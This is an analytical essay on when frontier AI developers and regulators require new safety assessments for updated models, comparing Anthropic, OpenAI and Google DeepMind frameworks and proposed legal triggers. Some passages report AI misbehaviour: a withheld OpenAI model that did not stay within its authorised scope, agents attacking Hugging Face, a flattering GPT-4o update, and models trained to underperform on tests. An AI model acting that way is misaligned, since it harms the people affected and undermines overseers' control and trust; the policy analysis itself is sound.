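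In another footnote, Anthropic estimated informally that post-training enhancements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year. At that rate, six months of enhancements would be worth a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3). A fourfold gain would take about 15 months on average, well beyond the six-month interval.

But a single update can bring a far larger gain than average. Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training was a factor of about ten. If Anthropic had released an update like that two months after a full assessment, the calendar trigger would not have required a new assessment for another four months, and the gain might not have counted toward the compute trigger at all. The Responsible Scaling Officer would then have had to decide whether an earlier assessment was needed.

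For a full assessment, Anthropic had to argue that it had identified the most likely ways of misusing the model, test versions without the safety training that might hide a capability, and forecast whether further training would raise the scores before the next round of testing. It put the findings in a Capability Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to deploy the model, they had to share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about the policy.

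### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet upgrade

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet one week after this policy took effect. In the model card addendum, Anthropic wrote that the upgrade and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol". It didn't explain why, but the dates suggest why the calendar trigger didn't apply. An October 2024 entry on Anthropic's policy web page (Anthropic, 2026) refers to two past assessments. The later one was for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months before the upgrade.

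The first version of the policy, from September 2023, allowed only three months between assessments. If the June assessment was the latest, the next full assessment would have been due in September, before the upgrade's release. Under the new six-month interval, it was not due until about December.

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because testing every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods. Its most recent evaluations had finished three days late, and Anthropic wrote that the delay had improved them. Some of the evaluations still lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The old rule was also unclear, and a reader commenting on *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* asked whether the three-month limit applied during training or only afterwards.

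Anthropic's voluntary tests, and those by the US and UK institutes, covered much of what a full assessment would have covered. The addendum doesn't state whether Anthropic also made the forecasts or wrote the Capability Report that a full assessment would have required.

A model can become stronger in every risk area and still not count as "notably more capable" if each gain is equivalent to less than a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic published no effective-compute figure for the upgrade, so outsiders can't check whether it fell below that threshold.

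### Regular reports since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped both triggers. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. It doesn't have to publish one with each release, but if it deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model affects the report's analysis. The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable".

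Anthropic's regular reports suit post-training updates better than a compute trigger does, because they have to cover an updated model even if the update took almost no compute and nobody at the company considered it significant.

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times by July. Version 3.4 (2026) requires a new risk analysis when a newly deployed model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere. If Anthropic releases two modest updates in a row and publishes a risk analysis of the first, the second needs its own only if it is significantly more capable than the first. If Anthropic publishes no analysis of the first, the gains from both count together. A series of small updates therefore can't avoid the rule indefinitely unless Anthropic publishes analyses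 of some of them.

An update could still be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covered it, unless Anthropic judged it significantly more capable and published an analysis sooner. Version 3.4 lets a report describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. An update released the day after that cutoff would be left out, and the next report might come six months later.

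Whether an update requires a new assessment also depends on which risks the policy covers. The October 2024 policy listed cyber operations as a capability that Anthropic would keep assessing, and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum covered it. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that version 3.0 removed the references to cyber operations. Version 3.4's rule for individual models concerns chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Under version 3.4, an update that greatly improved a model's hacking ability might not require a published analysis of that risk, though Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents.

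### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI set its first numerical trigger in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) dropped the doubling rule and applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that OpenAI's safeguards don't already cover. An incremental update can qualify if it brings an unexpectedly large capability gain.

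This rule is slightly circular, because OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether the gain is unexpectedly large. OpenAI handles this by running quick automated tests often and adding in-depth expert reviews. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes this as a way to keep up with faster model updates, and also mentions reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

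OpenAI also narrowed its list of risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revised framework would therefore not require an assessment solely because an update made a model much more persuasive.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 set the aim of running new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version dropped both figures and called for regular testing instead, with more frequent tests if rapid progress made the company's safety margin look too small.

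| Policy | When it calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and elicitation |
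| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regularly, with no fixed interval |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When an update could plausibly reach a dangerous capability that existing safeguards don't cover |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Every three to six months, and for a "significantly more capable" model |

The numerical thresholds were less precise than they look. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question, so two companies could have tested the same update and disagreed about whether effective compute had doubled. But outsiders could at least ask about a published number. The phrases "significantly more capable" and "unexpectedly large" leave a developer much more room to decide that nothing needs reporting.

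### GPT-4.1 had no system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April 2025, the day before it published version 2 of its framework. Its argument that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" has some merit. OpenAI had published system cards for stronger models, including o1 and GPT-4.5, and a weaker model may add little risk if a stronger one is already available with adequate safeguards. OpenAI may still have run the tests for GPT-4.1, but without a card, outsiders couldn't read the results.

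But whether a model is at the frontier depends on what else the company sells, not on how much the model has improved. GPT-4.1 scored about 20 points higher on GPQA than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so anyone using OpenAI's GPT-4o system card to judge GPT-4.1 would have been reading about a much weaker model. GPT-4.1 was also cheaper, so a user could afford more attempts at a task such as hacking.

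Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised a related objection on X that week. He wrote that version 2 had quietly weakened OpenAI's 2023 commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Reasonable people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, but he thought OpenAI should have been open about the change.

### The update that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly kept the base for further training.

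The problem was how the model tended to behave, whereas the Preparedness Framework's thresholds mainly concern capabilities. According to The Decoder, version 2 put related problems, such as bypassing safety mechanisms, among risks that OpenAI did not yet understand well enough to test for properly. It is therefore unclear whether the framework required OpenAI to withhold the model or the company chose to. After a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems stop a launch, and withholding this model is consistent with that promise.

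OpenAI had already tightened its controls on training that summer. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites its agents' attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The company paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

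These pauses show that testing an update only before release is too late if the model could attack other systems during training. Version 2 already required safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI has since made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more compute, and is rewriting the framework.

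OpenAI found a problem in an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, and held the update back. It is hard to tell how often developers do this, because they rarely announce the versions they reject. The public learned of this one from the press. OpenAI also kept the base model, so it could train another model from it.

### Should small updates get lighter checks?

The best argument for lighter checks is that thorough tests take time. Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval suggests that a strict schedule can produce worse tests, and a rushed test that misses a dangerous capability may be more misleading than no test. OpenAI's mix of automated tests and occasional expert reviews is a reasonable response, provided the automated tests are sensitive enough to show when a review is needed.

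Developers can also argue that a good assessment already allows for later updates. Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless post-training methods advanced surprisingly fast. If the model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic could safely update it for several months without another full assessment.

That argument depends on measuring the margin, which Anthropic found it couldn't do well. Its first policy required a sixfold safety margin, but Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish one. The October 2024 policy dropped the number because the science wasn't mature enough to support it. V4-Flash's jump in cybersecurity within about three months suggests that a margin that looks large enough at one assessment could disappear before the next.

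Williams and Freund criticise version 3.0 more broadly for letting Anthropic set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to leave out of its public reports, while requiring outside review only in narrow circumstances. Version 3.2 partly answers this objection by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review, but this doesn't help with an update that Anthropic decides is too small to analyse before the next Risk Report.

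Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. Anthropic said it made the change partly because, under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could force the company to add very expensive safeguards or stop work, which gave it an incentive not to declare. Under version 3.0, calling an update "significantly more capable" only obliges Anthropic to publish a discussion of the update's risks. The company therefore has less reason to play down an improvement, but declaring one also does less to stop a dangerous update.

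## What kinds of rule could keep up with a changing model?

A hypothetical developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases it in January. Every two months it trains the latest snapshot with another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (7.5% of the pretraining compute) and releases the result under the same name. The first update doubles the model's score on a hacking test from 20% to 40%, and each of the next four adds five percentage points. This example is realistic. DeepSeek reported a post-training budget for V3.2 of over 10% of the pretraining cost, and V4-Flash's cybersecurity score almost doubled in one update.

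| Snapshot | Total compute (FLOP) | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California threshold (10²⁶) | All updates as a share of pretraining | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below | 0% | 20% |
| March | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | Above, same model | Below | 7.5% | 40% |
| May | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | Above, same model | Below | 15% | 45% |
| July | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | Above, same model | Below | 22.5% | 50% |
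| September | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Above, same model | Above | 30% | 55% |
| November | 1.10 × 10²⁶ | Above, same model | Above | 37.5% | 60% |

The March update brings by far the largest gain, but the model crosses no compute threshold that month. In the EU, the model has been above the threshold since January, so the developer has to judge for itself whether the change is material. In California, the developer would first have to file a report in September, for an update that added five points. If it restarted from the pretrained model for each update and repeated the post-training, total compute would stay at 8.6 × 10²⁵ and the developer might never have to file one.

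If an outside company had made all five updates, the EU's one-third test (here, 2.67 × 10²⁵ FLOP) would have made it responsible for the model only in November, when its own total reached 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If five companies had each made one update, none would have reached the threshold.

### Changing what the compute count includes

Regulators could keep the compute threshold but change how they count later training. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommended that the US count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that figure because they found that once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute, it improves a model's general performance by about 2%, a statistically significant gain.

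In the invented case, the outcome depends on whether the regulator adds the updates together. If it doesn't, none of them would ever count, because each is only 7.5%, and the official total would stay at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it does, they exceed 15% in July, and the total is the same as California's from then on.

The 15% figure also looks too high for reasoning training, since R1-Zero's reasoning training used at most about 2% of V3's pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* gives a reason to distrust any total that combines pretraining and reasoning compute. If OpenAI had spent o1's reasoning compute on more pretraining for GPT-4o, the model would hardly have improved. A combined total counts that compute the same either way, even though using it for reasoning training improved the model much more.

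Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute and suggest a safety buffer of about tenfold for future post-training improvements. A regulator worried about models above 10²⁶ FLOP would then set the threshold at 10²⁵, which would cover the invented model from January. But Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training is also about tenfold, so one advance could use up the whole buffer. A lower threshold also covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with 81 that would exceed 10²⁶.

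Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years to keep covering models of the same ability. Heim and Koessler also consider tying the threshold to the largest training run at the time. That would limit the number of models covered, but the threshold could rise above the invented model's training compute while updates were making the model more capable.

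In a 2024 paper quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The AI developer Cohere, which would have to comply with such rules, makes a similar case in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should only pick out models for closer examination. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk, but it doesn't settle when to examine a model again after an update.

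### Making test results the trigger

A regulator could tie duties to what a model can do, for example by requiring a full assessment whenever a snapshot scores at least ten points higher than the one before. This rule would require an assessment for the March update, which none of the compute rules did. It would not require one for any of the later updates, because each adds only five points, although together they add 20.

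A fixed score has a different weakness, because a large jump can stay below it. If the trigger were a score of 50%, the developer could double the model's score in March without an assessment and then need one in July for a gain of five points. Small updates would still trigger an assessment once they brought the score to 50%.

The argument for capability triggers is that capability is much more closely tied to risk than compute is, but capability is hard to measure. Heim and Koessler point out that it's hard to prove a model lacks an ability, that small changes to a prompt can change the score, and that a company can choose convenient tests or train a model to do badly on them. A model also can't be tested before it exists, so a regulator would need another way to decide which training runs require precautions.

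Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that if discovering a dangerous capability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. This could do a lot of harm, because much of what the public currently knows about these risks comes from developers' own research.

Heim and Koessler's two-stage system, which Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defends, partly solves this. A compute threshold determines which models need testing, and the test results determine which further rules apply. A developer above the threshold has to run the tests whatever it expects to find, so it can't avoid regulation by not testing. It could still test poorly, for example by using a weak harness or allowing one attempt where an attacker would make a hundred. The regulator would therefore have to specify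 the test conditions or have someone else run the tests.

### Testing on a fixed schedule

Heim and Koessler suggest repeating capability tests periodically and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family. Developers can easily manipulate the rule about families, because they decide what to call a family. The periodic tests are more useful, since nobody has to decide whether a particular update was large.

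A schedule also handles small updates well, because each test covers everything that has changed since the last one. If the invented developer tested its current model every six months, the July test would include the gains from March, May and July. The drawback is that customers, including any hackers among them, would have used the March snapshot and its successor for four months before the test.

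More frequent testing would shorten the wait but cost more, and the published proposals contain few figures on how much. Heim and Koessler write only that comprehensive evaluations take significant effort. By a rough calculation, detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges would take about 42 runs per snapshot, which could use up to 4.2 billion tokens. At GPT-4.1's launch prices, that many tokens would cost between $8,400 and $33,600, depending on the mix of input and output.

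Testing a newer model might cost several times as much, and a full assessment includes many such tests. The tokens would still be a minor expense for this developer, whose pretraining would have cost about $56 million, based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations.

Staff time is probably the tighter limit, as it was for Anthropic when it tested every three months. A developer could run automated tests that need little staff time on every snapshot, and do the full assessment on schedule. OpenAI's policy and the EU's Code of Practice set out different versions of this approach. In the invented case, an automated hacking test would probably have shown in March that the full assessment couldn't wait until July.

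### Measuring from the last full assessment

If each snapshot is compared with the last one that had a full assessment, gains from several small updates can add up to trigger a new assessment. Under the ten-point rule, the March snapshot needs an assessment because it scores 20 points more than January's. March, at 40%, then becomes the reference point. May's snapshot scores only five points more than March's, but July's scores ten points more and needs an assessment. July then becomes the reference point, and November's snapshot needs an assessment in turn.

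*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure whether a modified model has changed so much that a regulator might treat it as a new one. The method is to score both versions in four broad cognitive domains and add up the absolute differences, a measure called the L1 distance.

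Suppose four updates each raise a different one of the four scores by five points. The L1 distance from the original is then 20. The largest single difference, called the L∞ distance, is 5, so a regulator using that measure could miss a broad improvement. If all four updates raise the same score, both distances are 20. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because the distances of successive updates add up to the total, as long as the updates affect different abilities or move each ability in a consistent direction.

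The L1 distance has drawbacks as a safety trigger. It treats a loss of ten points the same as a gain of ten. It also accumulates random error, because it counts every difference as positive, so errors can't cancel. If the difference in each domain has a standard error of two points, two tests of an unchanged model would give an average distance of about six points. A regulator would have to set the trigger well above that or require larger tests.

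Four broad scores might also hide a large improvement in a narrow skill such as hacking. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe another measure, CAPA, that compares the two models' answers question by question. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. If observed agreement is 0.85 and chance agreement is 0.70, CAPA is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. A tester can apply it to questions in one field, but a low value shows only that the answers differ, not that the model has become better or more dangerous. For severe risks, a profile of dangerous skills that counts only gains would be more useful than either measure.

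Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to decide the size of the trigger. They also suggest that regulators might use proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of fine-tuning data or compute, if experiments show that these predict changes in behaviour. Whichever measure a regulator chose, the developer would have to keep the reference snapshot available so that testers could run the old and new versions in the same harness.

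### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices plan updates before they sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what a plan should contain: the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new marketing submission for each one.

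The agency first finalised this guidance in December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The EU has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the original assessment.

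A plan for the invented model might allow the developer to refresh its knowledge, adjust its tone and add reasoning training, provided its hacking score stayed within ten points of the last assessed snapshot's score. The March snapshot would break that limit, so the developer would need a review before releasing it. The limit has to apply to the total change since the last assessed snapshot, because all the later updates would stay within the plan if each were measured separately.

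Such a plan would save regulators from repeating the same review, and developers would benefit from knowing in advance which updates they could release freely. The advocacy group ARI (2026) claimed in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Officials with that much discretion could respond to any worrying update, but developers couldn't plan around their decisions.

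The comparison with medicine is weakest on the question of purpose. A device that detects fractures in X-rays has one job, and its maker can test whether an update makes it better or worse at that job. The purpose of a general-purpose model is harder to define, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for setting limits in advance on how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt anyone will develop one soon.

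A regulator could avoid this problem by setting limits for the updated model's test results instead of asking the developer to predict them. The developer would lose some of the certainty that makes plans attractive, because it would have to pay for the training before knowing whether the update qualified. The limits would also cover only behaviour that someone had thought to test.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a model that recommended urgent care in 10.8% of cases after fine-tuning, down from 29.0%. A plan that limited only gains in dangerous skills would have allowed this update. The sample report treats the drop as relevant to whether the update is a substantial modification under EU law, but leaves the decision to lawyers because the law sets no numerical threshold.

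### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach duties to companies instead of models. Their illustrative law would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general AI. They argue that spending and company structure change more slowly than training methods and are easier for legislators without technical expertise to follow.

They think requiring a full disclosure for every minor change to a model's weights would be unworkable, but that any general definition of a "new model" could easily miss changes that matter. Under their proposal, a covered company would instead report at regular intervals on whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to increase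 capability substantially, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

The invented developer would be covered in January if it spent enough, and it would owe the same regular reports however it named or trained its snapshots. A series of small updates couldn't escape reporting, because each report would cover the company's current models. But the March update would require an early report only if the developer expected a "substantial" gain, the same word that causes trouble in California's law. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring capabilities would still be difficult. They claim only that nobody would also have to argue about where one model ends and the next begins.

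This approach also covers risks that don't come from any single model. In one of their examples, a company has a highly autonomous model with no specialist knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. Someone who used the two together could create a danger that testing each model separately would miss.

A company might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat businesses under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies.

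Small companies are a more serious gap. The chip time for DeepSeek's R1 training cost $294,000, about 0.03% of the proposed $1 billion threshold. A company that downloaded a strong open-weight model could pay for many updates of that size without being covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They also discuss a mixed rule that would cover all the activities of any company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, but a company making small updates to someone else's model could escape that too.

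ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects to letting developers set their own safety standards. It claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments in the past two years. The objection to self-set standards doesn't extend to attaching duties to companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's framework would allow anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face.

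### Registering every snapshot

*It's Time to Create a National Registry* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) was an early call for a government register of AI models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends registration above a compute or cost threshold, arguing that a badly placed threshold does little harm. Some companies would do more paperwork than regulators intended, but the government would learn much more about advanced models.

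A register designed for updates would need an entry for each snapshot, not just each model. The entry could include a hash of the weights, the earlier snapshot it was trained from, the compute added and the results of a few standard tests. The developer would also give notice whenever it pointed an alias at a different snapshot. For the invented model, the entries would show the rising compute total and the jump in the hacking score in March.

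Registration wouldn't prevent anyone from releasing a dangerous update, and the entries would be useful only if a regulator read them. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" alias covered ten documented releases in 19 months, so the number of entries should be manageable. Companies would probably object to revealing which models share a base or how much compute they used, but the regulator could keep those details confidential and publish the rest.

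But regulators would need that information for most of the other designs. They can't add up the compute in a series of updates, or measure the change since the last assessment, unless they know which snapshot came from which. In the earlier example, each of the five outside companies could truthfully report an update of 7.5%, and only a record linking all five would show that together they had added 37.5%.

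Outsiders could help check whether the public part of the register was complete by running a cheap test every hour, such as the tied-prompt test. If the output changed and no new entry appeared, a regulator could compare the hash of the weights in use with the hash in the register.
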